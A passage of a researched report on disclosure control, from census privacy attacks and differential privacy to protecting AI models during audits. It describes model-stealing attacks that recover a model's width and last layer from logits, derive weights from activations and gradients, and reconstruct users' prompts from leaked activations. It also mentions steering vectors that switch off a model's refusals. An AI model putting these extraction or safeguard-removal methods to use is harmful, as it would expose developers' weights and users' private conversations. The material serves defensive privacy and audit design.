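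Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, found a way round the third rule by using questions that match different people but whose true answers must add up to the same total. For example, an attacker who wants the number of 25-year-olds in a suburb could ask how many work in farming or mining and how many do not, then add the two counts. She could then repeat this with a different pair of industries. The true total stays the same, but each count covers a new set of people and so receives new noise.

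If the noise on each count is between −2 and 2, the average of 200 such totals will typically be within about 0.15 of the truth, and rounding it gives the exact number. This would take 400 questions, two for each total. Asghar and Kaafar also used 400 questions for each value in their test, and recovered every count in a column with more than 100 possible values. They could tell real zeros from small counts that the software had hidden. They could also discover the range of the noise when it was secret, with a success rate above 95% after only 200 questions if the range was ±5.

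They ran the test on synthetic data, through an interface to the same algorithm, partly because they thought it wrong to attack real census records. The test therefore shows that the algorithm was vulnerable, but not that anyone had recovered real people's answers. TableBuilder had no API at the time, so an attacker would have had to write scripts to operate its web pages.

*QuerySnout* (2022) describes another weakness created by the rule about identical noise. An attacker asks two questions that differ only in whether they could include her target. If the target lacks the characteristic in question, both questions match the same people and get the same noise. Equal answers therefore suggest that the target lacks it.

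The ABS rejected the academics' claims as "incorrect and alarmist" in its *Response to criticism of ABS TableBuilder tool* (2019). In its *ABS response to TableBuilder article*, the agency said it also puts characteristics such as occupation into broad groups, removes dates of birth and monitors how people use the tool. It added that it had not told the researchers about all its protections.

iTnews' *Algorithm flaw meant Census responses could be identified* nevertheless reported that, according to the ABS, it had addressed the vulnerability. TableBuilder did not give up small amounts of noise. *Statistical modelling under differential privacy constraints* (2023) describes it as still adding them, and says that the published documents are not detailed enough to reconstruct exactly how. Monitoring could well catch someone who asks 400 strange questions about one suburb. Outsiders cannot judge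 protections that the ABS keeps secret, though, and the secret range of the noise turned out to be easy to discover.

### Diffix

Aircloak sold a more ambitious system called Diffix. Its designers claimed that it allowed unlimited questions with less noise than differential privacy would need, and that it met the European Union's definition of anonymisation on its own. According to *QueryCheetah* (2024), it relied mainly on refusing questions about small groups, adding noise and rounding the answers. The noise was "sticky": Diffix computed it partly from a secret number and the wording of each condition in the question, so repeating a question always gave the same answer.

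Aircloak offered researchers rewards for successful attacks on Diffix. In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) used a version of the 2003 reconstruction method on the production system, which Aircloak had loaded with a real dataset in a test environment. The attack succeeded, and they concluded that Diffix was vulnerable because it answered unlimited questions very accurately.

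*When the Signal is in the Noise* (2018) extracted information from the sticky noise itself. Its differential attack uses pairs of questions with mostly the same conditions. Subtracting one answer from the other cancels much of the noise, and what remains tends to vary differently depending on whether the target has a private attribute. A statistical test then picks the more likely case. The attack was right 89.4% of the time on synthetic data chosen to suit it, when the attacker knew five attributes of the target.

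A second attack in the same paper adds dummy conditions to a question, which change the answer noticeably or hardly at all depending on the target's private attribute. The attack selected 55.4% of users as suitable targets and inferred the attribute correctly for 91.7% of them, using at most 32 questions per person. A limit of 100 questions per analyst would still let an analyst expose several people.

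Aircloak responded by restricting some of the functions analysts could use in their questions. The attacks and repairs continued for years. *QueryCheetah* explains that each new set of defences led researchers to look for new weaknesses, which produced several versions of Diffix. *QuerySnout* has since automated the discovery of attacks, and a fully automated method has found stronger ways to infer private attributes from Diffix than people had found by hand.

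*Diffix Elm* (2022) describes a version that makes a more basic change by not letting analysts choose which people each answer covers. Reconstruction depends on that choice. Elm's designers also tested it against a modified form of the attack. But the change removes much of the freedom that made the original Diffix attractive.

### Overlap limits and query auditing

Differencing needs two groups that are almost the same, so a server could refuse questions whose groups overlap too much. In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton studied how hard it is to protect a database from users who combine a series of answers. Limiting overlap makes an attacker ask more questions but does not necessarily stop her.

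Suppose Ann and Bob together earn £70,000, Bob and Cat earn £80,000, and Ann and Cat earn £90,000. Any two of these groups have only one person in common. Adding the two totals that include Ann and subtracting the third gives £80,000, which is twice Ann's salary. The same method works for larger groups but takes more questions.

Overlap limits also use up the database quickly. If every question must cover at least 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and no two questions may share more than a handful of patients, the server can answer only about ten questions. After that it must refuse everybody, including researchers who have not asked anything.

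Query auditing is more precise. Before answering, the server checks whether the new answer, combined with all the earlier ones, would reveal something forbidden. This check has to take account of what kind of data it protects. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with four secret values:

- x + y + w = 1
- y + z = 1
- x + z = 1

The equations have only one solution if each value is a yes-or-no diagnosis, written as 1 or 0, but would have many if the values could be any numbers. The last two equations show that x and y are equal. They cannot both be 1, because the first total would then be at least 2. So x and y are 0, while w and z are 1.

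A refusal can reveal data too. In another of Shmatikov's examples, an analyst asks for the sum of three numbers and learns that it is 15. She then asks for the largest of the three, and the server refuses. If the largest were 8, the server could have answered, since she would not know which of the three it was. An answer would reveal an individual value only if the largest were 5, because all three would then have to be 5. She can therefore work out from the refusal that all three numbers are 5.

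Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed simulatable auditing in 2005 to prevent this. The server decides whether to answer from the new question and the earlier questions and answers, without using the secret values. The analyst has the same information and could work out the decision herself, so she learns nothing new from a refusal. In the example, the server would refuse whatever the three numbers were, because the largest might be 5.

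The disadvantage is that the server also refuses many questions whose true answers would have been harmless. Any kind of auditing is difficult when analysts can write complex questions, and Asghar and Kaafar note that it may be impossible to program. Auditing also fails if two analysts with separate accounts share their answers, unless the server treats all its users as one person.

### Random samples, noise and restricted functions

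A server can also calculate each answer from a random sample of the matching records. The analyst then can't be sure whether a difference of one comes from her target or from the choice of sample. If the server draws a new sample each time, she can repeat the question and average the answers. If it always uses the same sample for the same group, she can estimate the group's count by combining answers about other groups in different ways, as the attack on TableBuilder did.

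Answering every question from the same hidden sample is no safer if people can query it without limit. *AuditLock* (2026), which is about checking the quality of synthetic data against a private sample, applies Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction method to this case. Attackers often know who is in such a sample, for example from a published list of record numbers, so they only need to recover those people's sensitive values.

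Adding noise fails similarly if the amount stays fixed as the number of questions grows. Asghar and Kaafar consider several repairs for TableBuilder and prefer increasing the noise with the number of questions. This is sound in principle, but later users get worse answers than earlier ones unless the custodian also limits how many questions it accepts.

Restricting the available functions can block particular attacks, such as a regression on a reciprocal, but it does less to stop an analyst from combining simple answers. Denning and colleagues doubted that limiting the kinds of questions allowed would help much, because adding and subtracting the answers to simple questions can produce the answer to a complicated one. TableBuilder is evidence for their view, since its menu already allowed little more than counts.

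### Questions about a model

*21st Century Statistical Disclosure Limitation* (2023) argues that agencies can manage the risk only if they measure and control how much each release adds to what they have already published. Differential privacy is one formal way to track this for records about people.

A server that ran auditors' probes on a protected AI model would also need some account of this kind, because an auditor can recover raw activations by combining enough probe scores. For a layer with 5,120 activations, 5,120 different probes on the same prompt would be enough. A reviewer checking scores one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them, and capping the size of each result would not help if the auditor could submit more jobs later. Rounding the scores would slow her down, but she could compensate by running more probes. Enough answers can also expose some of a model's parameters.

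Most of these attacks take deliberate effort, and a developer with a few vetted auditors faces less risk than the operator of a public website. The developer could see in its logs if someone ran thousands of probes on one prompt. But an honest auditor might also run many probes on the same prompts to look for different kinds of deception, and two auditors might later publish results that reveal more together than separately. The developer would therefore need a single record of all the answers it had given to all auditors.

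The developer could also use that record to justify refusing an unwelcome question late in an audit. Simulatable auditing suggests a safeguard, which is to base each refusal only on the new question and on earlier questions and answers. The auditor can then check each refusal herself, and the developer cannot look at the result first and then decide it is too revealing to release.

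## Privacy budgets and the dispute over the 2020 US Census

A custodian that records every answer it has given still needs a way to add up what those answers reveal. Differential privacy provides one for records about people, and the 2020 US census was one of its largest tests. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department banned the method from new census statistics, after years of argument over whether the privacy risk was real and whether the method made the statistics too inaccurate.

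### What differential privacy guarantees

Take two versions of a medical practice's records, x and x′, which are identical except that only one of them includes a certain patient. A program M that adds random noise to its answers is differentially private if, for every possible set of results E,

P(M(x) in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) in E)

P stands for probability, and the rule must also hold with x and x′ swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits how far the two probabilities can differ. If ε is 0.1, no result can be more than about 11% more likely with the patient's record than without it. If ε is 1, a result can be up to 2.7 times as likely, and someone who thought there was a 50% chance that her neighbour was in the data could become at most 73% sure after seeing the result.

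The usual method for a count is to add Laplace noise. An error of size z has a probability proportional to e^(−|z|/b), where the scale b is the average size of the noise. Suppose 212 patients, including the neighbour, have depression and the server reports 215, so the noise was 3. Without her, the true count would be 211 and the noise would have to be 4, which is less likely by a factor of e^(1/b). Setting b to 1/ε makes this factor e^ε, which satisfies the definition.

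If the server gives two answers, with epsilons of ε₁ and ε₂, the factors multiply, so the pair is at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂) times as likely with the neighbour's record as without it. This property, called composition, holds even if the analyst chooses her second question after seeing the first answer. It lets a custodian set a total epsilon as a privacy budget and subtract each answer's epsilon from it.

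Suppose a custodian allows a total epsilon of 1 and splits it equally over 100 counts. Each count gets 0.01, so its noise has a scale of 1/0.01, or 100. About half the answers will be wrong by more than 69, and one in twenty by more than 300. Errors of this size hardly matter for a count of 50,000, but they make a count of 40 useless. Asking one question 100 times and averaging the answers doesn't help, because the average is typically ten times as far off as a single answer that uses the whole budget.

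Less noise is sometimes enough. If the 100 counts are the cells of one table and each patient belongs in only one cell, adding a patient changes only one count, so a scale of 1 is enough for every count. Custodians can also use Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, under a slightly looser definition that adds a tiny allowance, δ, to the right-hand side of the inequality. The noise then grows with the square root of the number of counts, so each of 100 overlapping counts needs ten times as much noise as a single count, instead of 100 times.

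### Rebuilding the 2010 census from its tables

From 1990 to 2010 the Census Bureau protected its census tables mainly by record swapping, which exchanges some households' records with those of households elsewhere. The Bureau kept the details secret because publishing them would have weakened the protection. It applied stricter rules to individual records than to tables because it assumed that combining people's data into totals helped protect their privacy.

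Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. Many of them worked or had worked for the Bureau, and several helped design its new system. The Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single census blocks, which can have just one resident. The team took 34 of the 180 sets of tables, treated each count as an equation about the residents, and used commercial software to find a list of people that fitted all the equations.

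One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, has 16 residents. Some census tables show the number of men and women in each age group, another shows four White and twelve Black residents, and others list sex and age for each race. Only one list of 16 people matches all the tables. That list includes just one man aged 67 to 69, who is White and not Hispanic, so anyone who knows his name, address and age can look up his answers on race and ethnicity.

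The team proved that only one list of residents' sex, age group, race and ethnicity was possible for 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Dinur and Nissim had predicted such reconstructions with a theorem 20 years earlier. The lists matched the file after swapping, so they still contained deliberate errors, but 92% of the reconstructed records agreed with the original ones.

The researchers then attached names to the reconstructed records by matching them on block, sex and age to commercial databases bought around 2010. They used the reconstruction to fill in each person's race and ethnicity. They attempted 166 million matches, of which 68 million proved correct when checked against the confidential census file. To simulate an attacker with much better information, they repeated the test using identities, addresses and ages from the census itself, and 208 million of 268 million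 matches were correct.

### Whether the reconstruction beat guessing

Ruggles and Van Riper, among other critics, argued in 2022 that guessing would do about as well. If nearly everyone on a block is White, a guess of "White" is usually right. Abowd and colleagues tested two kinds of guess and found that the critics were right about the country as a whole. The table shows the share of attempted matches with the correct race and ethnicity.

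| Method | Everyone, commercial data | Everyone, census-quality data | Unusual residents, census-quality data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Guess the block's most common answer | 45.9% | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's answers | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.2% |

The last column covers people who are not of their block's most common race and ethnicity, who share their sex and age group with no one else there, and whose block has only one possible reconstruction. Reconstruction nearly always succeeds for these people, even though guessing almost never does.

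The dispute was partly about what counts as a breach. Abowd and colleagues count only what an attacker learns because a particular person answered the census. They give the example of a woman in Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents are White. Anyone could guess her race with high confidence even if she had never answered, so they don't count that guess as a breach. In a 2023 reply, Jarmin and colleagues accuse Kenny and co-authors, who had studied the new system in 2021, of missing this distinction.

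The results in the last column are good evidence against the guessing objection, but they concern far fewer people than the headline figures. The attack correctly identified about 2.3 million of these unusual residents with census-quality data, and 560,000 with the commercial databases. A looser definition covers 24 million people who lived in blocks with fewer than 100 residents and differed from their block's most common answer. The attack was right more than half the time for this group. It revealed only race and ethnicity, which many people do not hide. The researchers say that other tables could expose a same-sex marriage or an adopted child, but they did not test this.

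Muralidhar (2022) raised a different objection in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*. Responding to the Bureau researchers' earlier claim of 179 million re-identifications, he argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables, each giving people different identities. He can be right about the number of reconstructions, since roughly 1.9 million blocks have more than one solution. Even if each had only two, there would be 2 to the power of 1.9 million possible national lists. But the records of the same 97 million people would be identical in every list. Abowd and colleagues therefore measured how much the solutions can differ, and found that at most about 20% of the records in any solution can disagree with the Bureau's swapped file.

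### How TopDown adds noise

For 2020 the Bureau replaced swapping with an algorithm called TopDown. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) explains how it protected the redistricting data, which states use to draw voting districts. TopDown counts people by race, ethnicity, voting age and type of housing for the nation, then for states, counties, tracts, groups of blocks and single blocks, and adds Gaussian noise to the counts at every level.

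A noisy count can be negative, and the counts for a state's counties may not add up to the state's total. The software therefore looks for non-negative whole numbers close to the noisy counts. It starts with the nation and works down to smaller areas, and *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) describes how the results at each level constrain those at the next. The result is a file with one artificial record per resident, from which the Bureau makes its tables. This step uses none of the confidential counts except a few that the Bureau had decided to publish exactly, so it uses no more of the privacy budget.

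The privacy accounting does not cover the exact figures, including each state's population, which determines its seats in Congress, and the number of homes in each block. *Census TopDown* (2022), an outside study of redistricting, describes the system's overall guarantees as poorly understood.

The Bureau measured its budget with a parameter called rho, ρ, which is more convenient for Gaussian noise. It set ρ at 2.63 for the redistricting data. A standard formula converts this to epsilon:

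ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With δ at 10⁻¹⁰, the value the Bureau used in public presentations, ε is about 18.2. Since e^18.2 is about 80 million, the inequality would allow some results to be 80 million times more likely with one version of a person's record than with another. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues warn that a single pair of ε and δ gives a very incomplete picture. Still, an ε this large offers little reassurance by itself, and attacking the system provides better evidence.

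When Abowd, Adams and colleagues ran the new system on the 2010 records and repeated their attack, its accuracy for the unusual residents fell from 95% to 22%, about the same as guessing in proportion. Swapping half of all homes reduced it only to 78%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to swapping, because the experimental version of swapping they used did not concentrate on small blocks.

The same noise distorts the data for small places. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, 8% of the new system's records matched a real resident's sex, age group, race and ethnicity, compared with 74% under the swapping used in 2010. In blocks with at least 1,000 residents, the figures were 77% and 99%. The ban on negative numbers also biases the counts, because a true count of zero can only rise and other counts have to fall to compensate.

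Mapmakers combine many blocks, so some of these errors cancel out. For places with at least 500 people, the Bureau aimed to get the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population right to within five percentage points at least 95% of the time. That may be accurate enough for drawing a congressional district, but not for studying a village. Early tests alarmed many data users, and Alabama sued to block the system, according to *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, an NPR story published by Montana Public Radio (2026). The case ended without stopping the system, and states drew their maps from the noisy data.

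### The ban of 2026

In 2025 America First Legal, a law group co-founded by Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, sued the Bureau over its use of differential privacy in the 2020 census. A court ruled that the suit was too late, and the group filed a new one over a different statistical technique. On 4 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order that forbids the Bureau to use noise in any new statistical product. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) makes coarsening the preferred method, which means rounding figures or grouping people into broader categories. The Bureau may withhold figures only as a last resort.

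According to The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026), the Bureau's leaders interpret the ban to include swapping and most synthetic data as well as differential privacy, so the order does not bring back the methods of 2010. Johnson and Bowen argue in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the Bureau closer to its standards for the 1980 census.

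A Commerce spokesperson told NPR that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the department's figures, but did not respond when asked for examples. John Abowd, who led the Bureau's adoption of differential privacy as its chief scientist, expects most mapmakers to find heavily coarsened redistricting data unusable. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both.

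Some effects have already appeared. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that officials conceded the ban would make some data impossible to publish. *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*, also from Talking Points Memo, reports that the first results of the 2025 American Community Survey, a large yearly survey of households, came out six weeks late and that the releases normally due in December had no date.

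The Census Bureau has not yet chosen a method for 2030. Its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) promises a demonstration for public comment in mid-2027 and exempts reports by outside researchers at the research data centres, who may use other methods if they add a disclaimer. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census. A separate proposal, described in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Directs Staff to Keep Quiet During Comment Period*, would stop the census asking about race and ethnicity. This would remove the answers that the simulated attack exposed and the subject of four of the six redistricting tables from 2020.

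### Budgets compared with output checking

A privacy budget's main advantage is that it covers future releases, which output checkers cannot foresee. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues point out that when an agency hides some cells of a table, an attacker who learns one hidden value from elsewhere may be able to work out many others. Under differential privacy, outside knowledge does not weaken the limit on what a release adds, and the privacy losses from separate releases add up predictably. These guarantees cover only answers that the custodian counts against the budget, so they did not protect the exact state totals from the 2020 census.

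A checker usually distorts a single table less than added noise does. OpenSAFELY's rounding to the nearest five changes a count by at most two, far less than noise with a scale of 100. But a custodian can publish the exact distribution of the noise, so researchers can allow for it in their calculations, which they could not do with the Bureau's secret swapping. TopDown lost part of this benefit because the adjustments it makes after adding noise create errors that depend on the data.

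A privacy budget makes exploratory work harder. A researcher at a research data centre can try 50 regressions and ask for the release of one. If she could see only noisy results, all 50 would count against the budget, including the 49 she discards. Using half the budget on exploration would double the Laplace noise in her final answer. The Bureau largely avoided this problem because it knew in advance which tables it would publish.

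People still have to choose the limit. For the 2020 census, a committee of Bureau officials generally asked for the smallest budget that would make the data accurate enough for users, and accepted the resulting privacy loss. A threshold of seven patients is also a choice, but it is easier for an outsider to understand than a ρ of 2.63. In an AI audit, the developer might choose the budget, as LinkedIn's data managers did in the Christchurch Call pilot, and could set it low enough to hide an unwelcome result.

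### Budgets for logs and training records

A privacy budget suits an audit of user logs, because the custodian can treat each user as one record. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot gives advice on drug doses. The developer includes at most ten conversations per user, so one person can change the count by no more than ten. With an epsilon of 1, the Laplace noise has a scale of 10, which makes no practical difference to a true count of 30,000.

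Suppose the auditor asks how often the chatbot helped someone build a weapon, and the true answer is four conversations, all with the same user. Noise with a scale of 10 would hide them. The budget would be working as intended, since it exists to conceal what any one user did, but the audit would miss its most serious finding. Rare and dangerous events need a different procedure, such as having a few trusted people read the conversations.

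Training records raise a similar difficulty. An auditor could estimate how many documents in a collection mention influenza, with each document or author as the unit of privacy protection, but could not find out whether a particular author's book was in the collection, because the privacy guarantee is designed to hide that.

A developer could also use differential privacy while training the model. Every later audit of that model would then carry the same guarantee for people in the training data, without using more of the privacy budget, because the audit would only process a model that was already protected. But training the model this way would not stop anyone from copying its weights.

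### Why a budget does not fit a whole model

If the developer wants a budget to protect the model itself, x and x′ in the inequality become two different models. The audit's results must then be nearly the same for both, but an audit is useful only if its results depend on the model.

If a test that labels models honest or deceptive has an epsilon of 0.1 and passes an honest model 95% of the time, it must also pass a deceptive one at least 86% of the time. With an epsilon of 1, even the best possible test could be right only 73% of the time about both kinds of model. To be right 99% of the time, the auditor would need an epsilon of about 4.6. She could instead use that budget to learn one yes-or-no fact about the architecture just as reliably, because epsilon applies equally to audit findings and to secrets the developer has good reason to keep.

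Using a single weight as the unit looks more promising, because an auditor could not copy the model weight by weight from results that barely depended on any one weight. But to choose the noise, a custodian has to know how far one unit can change an answer. One patient changes a count by one, whereas changing a weight can affect every later step of the model's computation, and no small limit holds for every weight and every question. Enough noise for the worst case would probably drown out the finding. A valuable skill or training method may also leave traces across millions of weights, and hiding each weight would not hide that pattern, just as protecting each resident of Lincoln County does not hide that most of them are White.

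### Limiting the amount of information released

A developer could instead limit the total size of everything that leaves the secure environment. If all the results together take up B bits, there are at most 2^B possible sets of results, so the results cannot carry more than B bits of information about the weights, however cleverly the auditor wrote her code.

For example, a model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A one-megabyte limit would let out at most one part in 140,000 of that. Like epsilons, the sizes of separate releases add up, so one limit could cover several auditors even if they shared their results. The developer would have to count the information released through every channel, including refusals, error messages and how long each job took.

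This limit would suit an audit better than adding noise because short answers can be exact. For example, "The probe detected deception in 312 of 1,000 replies" takes up a few dozen bytes and can give the exact count.

However, the limit would protect only against large-scale copying. A thief who already had a similar model would need only the differences, which could be much smaller than the whole file. Some secrets are also very short. The number of layers fits in one byte, and a private person's name and phone number fit in a few dozen bytes. A steering vector that switches off a model's refusals might be ten kilobytes, so a limit of one megabyte would let out about a hundred such vectors.

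## Which results from a model's internals give something away

A size limit can stop an auditor from taking a whole model, but someone still has to decide whether each file is safe to release. At least seven things need protection in a model audit, and they matter to different people.

| Asset | Who could suffer from a leak | A result that could disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, and the public if thieves misuse the model | A large file of activations |
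| Architecture | The developer | The length of a steering vector |
| Training methods | The developer | A comparison of the model before and after one stage of training |
| Personal or copyrighted training text | The people described, or the authors | A passage that the model repeats word for word |
| User data | The users | Activations from their conversations |
| Hazardous knowledge | The public | A reply that explains how to make a weapon |
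| The auditor's own tests | The auditor, and anyone who relies on later audits | A list of questions that a developer could train on |

Training text is on the list because language models can memorise passages exactly. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies, links memorisation to how often a text occurs in the training data. Hazardous knowledge includes ways around a model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety classifiers (the programs that block dangerous requests) would learn things that could help attackers.

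A file that is harmless to one asset can expose another. Suppose an auditor wants to take away the activations a model produced for 1,000 prompts. If she wrote the prompts herself, the file contains no user data, but a rival might use it to work out some of the weights. If the prompts came from customers, the file could also expose their conversations. Instructions for making a nerve agent reveal nothing useful about the weights but are dangerous to publish.

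### Calculating a model's last layer from its answers

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used the ordinary answers of several commercial models to calculate each model's last layer, which produces the logits (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

This layer turns the model's final activations into one logit for each token, meaning each word or word fragment in the vocabulary:

z = Wg

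Here g is the list of final activations, W is the layer's matrix of weights and z is the list of logits. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but g usually has only a few thousand numbers, a length called the model's width.

A toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four words shows why the difference matters. The column headings give the activations for each prompt.

| Word | Weights | Prompt A: (3, 1) | Prompt B: (1, 2) | Prompt C: (4, 3) |
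|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| bird | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

An attacker sees only the logits in the last three columns. She notices that prompt C's logits are the sum of A's and B's. Every further prompt will also give some multiple of A's logits plus some multiple of B's, because the model has only two activations. She can conclude that the model's width is two.

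To attack a real model, she collects lists of logits for more prompts than the model's width and counts how many of the lists are independent. Rounding errors make this count unreliable, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which measures how much each independent direction contributes. These contributions drop sharply after the last real direction. On five of six open models, the estimate was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

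The calculation also gives the last layer's weights, up to an unknown linear transformation. If G is any invertible square matrix, the weights WG and the activations G⁻¹g produce the same logits as W and g, so the logits alone aren't enough to determine which pair the model uses.

No commercial API returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities, a rescaled form of the logits, for the five most likely tokens, and let users raise the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers raised the scores of four tokens at a time until they appeared in the top five with a reference token, and repeated this across the vocabulary. OpenAI allowed them to test five models and confirmed that the widths they found were correct.

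| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The estimates are for attacks the researchers chose not to carry out, to protect the weights. They also withheld two of the widths at OpenAI's request. But *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) described a very similar method at about the same time and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at 4,096.

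Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last layer, a small part of a model. OpenAI and Google nevertheless changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026), major models no longer accept the queries the attack relied on. But an auditor with grey-box access could avoid those restrictions because she would receive logits directly.

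### Later attacks and defences

Most models rescale their final activations to a fixed length before the last layer. The activations then lie on a sphere, which the last layer stretches into an ellipsoid. An attacker who works out the ellipsoid's shape can determine the unknown transformation up to a rotation.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) does this for a model with only a million weights. The number of logit lists required grows with the square of the model's width. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting enough of them would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights priced like GPT-4 Turbo. By a rough extrapolation, fitting the ellipsoid for a model of that size would then take thousands of years. An auditor inside the developer's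 system would not pay API prices, but if she had only logits, she would still have to do the same calculation.

Logits also reveal little about deeper layers. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy model in which 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output, so no number of queries would reveal them. Larger models may use more of their weights, so the proportion could be very different.

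Adding noise to the logits protects the last layer better than it protects the width. In Khilar's toy model, more noise made the recovered weights less accurate, but the width remained visible at every noise level tested. Boyle and colleagues found that an attacker could remove fresh random noise by repeating each query about 40 times and averaging the answers, much as Asghar and Kaafar did with TableBuilder. Multiplying the logits by random factors made the model's answers much worse but did not hide the width.

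The defence they prefer first transforms the logits, then adds noise computed from the final activations and a secret key, so the same prompt always gets the same noise. It withstood every attack they tried and reduced quality only a little. These tests don't rule out a better attack, since Diffix also relied on repeatable noise and researchers eventually found ways to exploit it.

The patterns that give away a model's width can also help an auditor. Finlayson and colleagues point out that each model's logits occupy a distinct space, so an outsider could use them to identify the model behind an API or notice an unannounced update. Their 2025 paper suggests giving a model's ellipsoid to a trusted third party. If a user complained about a harmful reply and the company denied producing it, the third party could check whether the reply's log-probabilities lay on the ellipsoid. In tests on open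 models, the correct model always fitted best by several orders of magnitude, even when compared with a slightly earlier version of itself.

This would make it very hard for a user to invent evidence. A developer could still fake an audit, because it knows its own model's ellipsoid and could adjust another model's outputs to fit.

### Activations and gradients from inner layers

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the last layer. But their attacker sees only the model's final outputs, whereas an auditor with white-box access can record a layer's inputs and outputs.

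In the toy model, suppose she knows the activations for prompts A and B as well as the logits. She can find the two weights for "bird", a and b, by solving

3a + b = 5
a + 2b = 0

which gives a = 2 and b = −1. These are the true weights, with no unknown transformation left, because she knows the activations themselves.

This works for any step inside a model that multiplies an input, x, by a matrix, M, to produce y = Mx. If x contains d numbers, d independent inputs and their outputs are enough to calculate M. If d is 16,384, a text of about 12,000 words could supply enough inputs and outputs. Storing the activations with limited precision would introduce some errors, but extra samples would reduce them.

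Sometimes the attacker can work out a layer's inputs herself. Carlini and colleagues cite an earlier attack on models that combined a public network with a private final layer. Anyone could run the public network to calculate what entered the private layer, then use the model's outputs to recover that layer's weights. A developer that adds its own layers to an openly released model would have the same weakness.

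The algebra is harder to apply to a whole layer of a language model. Each layer contains several matrices with nonlinear steps between them, so an auditor who records activations only between layers does not get the matrices directly. She would learn much more from the input and output of a single matrix, so a reviewer should be suspicious of a request for both.

Activations from between layers can still help someone imitate a layer. Engineers use such imitations to make models smaller. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a study of computer-vision models, describes a method that replaces a layer with one matrix, fitted to the activations before and after it. The matrix approximates what the layer did but does not contain its original weights.

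Gradients can expose the weights directly. For a step y = Mx, where M is a matrix of weights, the gradient of one number in y with respect to x is one row of M. If x has a width of 16,384, one such gradient would reveal 16,384 weights. Carlini and colleagues report that researchers showed in 2019 how to use gradients to copy small, two-layer networks almost exactly.

### Recovering prompts from activations

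Activations can also reveal the text a model was processing. In most chatbot models, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so someone who has the weights and leaked activations can recover the prompt one token at a time. She runs the model on different guesses for the first token until the activations match the leaked ones, then does the same for the second. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, she would need at most 500,000 guesses for a ten-token prompt.

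*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) cites a proof that, under certain conditions, no two prompts produce the same last-layer activations. The paper's own method uses gradients to find likely tokens, so an attacker doesn't have to try them all. On GPT-2, its most thorough setting recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts perfectly. In a comparison on 100 of those prompts, an existing program called SipIt recovered them all, taking less than a second per token. The attacker can check the result by running the recovered text through the model and comparing its activations with the original ones.

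Both attacks need the model's weights and the activations at every token. An outside auditor of a commercial model would not normally have the weights, so the results are more worrying for activations leaked from open models than for those leaked from closed ones. GPT-2 is also far smaller than current models.

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, consider an auditor who is allowed to read activations but secretly stores them to recover users' prompts. Using a Llama 3 model's weights and the activations from a middle layer, the researchers recovered most of a 4,112-token medical consultation. Their reconstruction scored 86.9 out of 100 on F1, which falls when the attacker misses tokens or adds wrong ones.

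Another of their attacks doesn't need the weights. The auditor sends her own prompts to the model, records the activations and trains a second model to translate them back into text. The attack scored 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. It is likely to work less well if her prompts differ greatly from the users', for example if she trains on general questions and the users write code.

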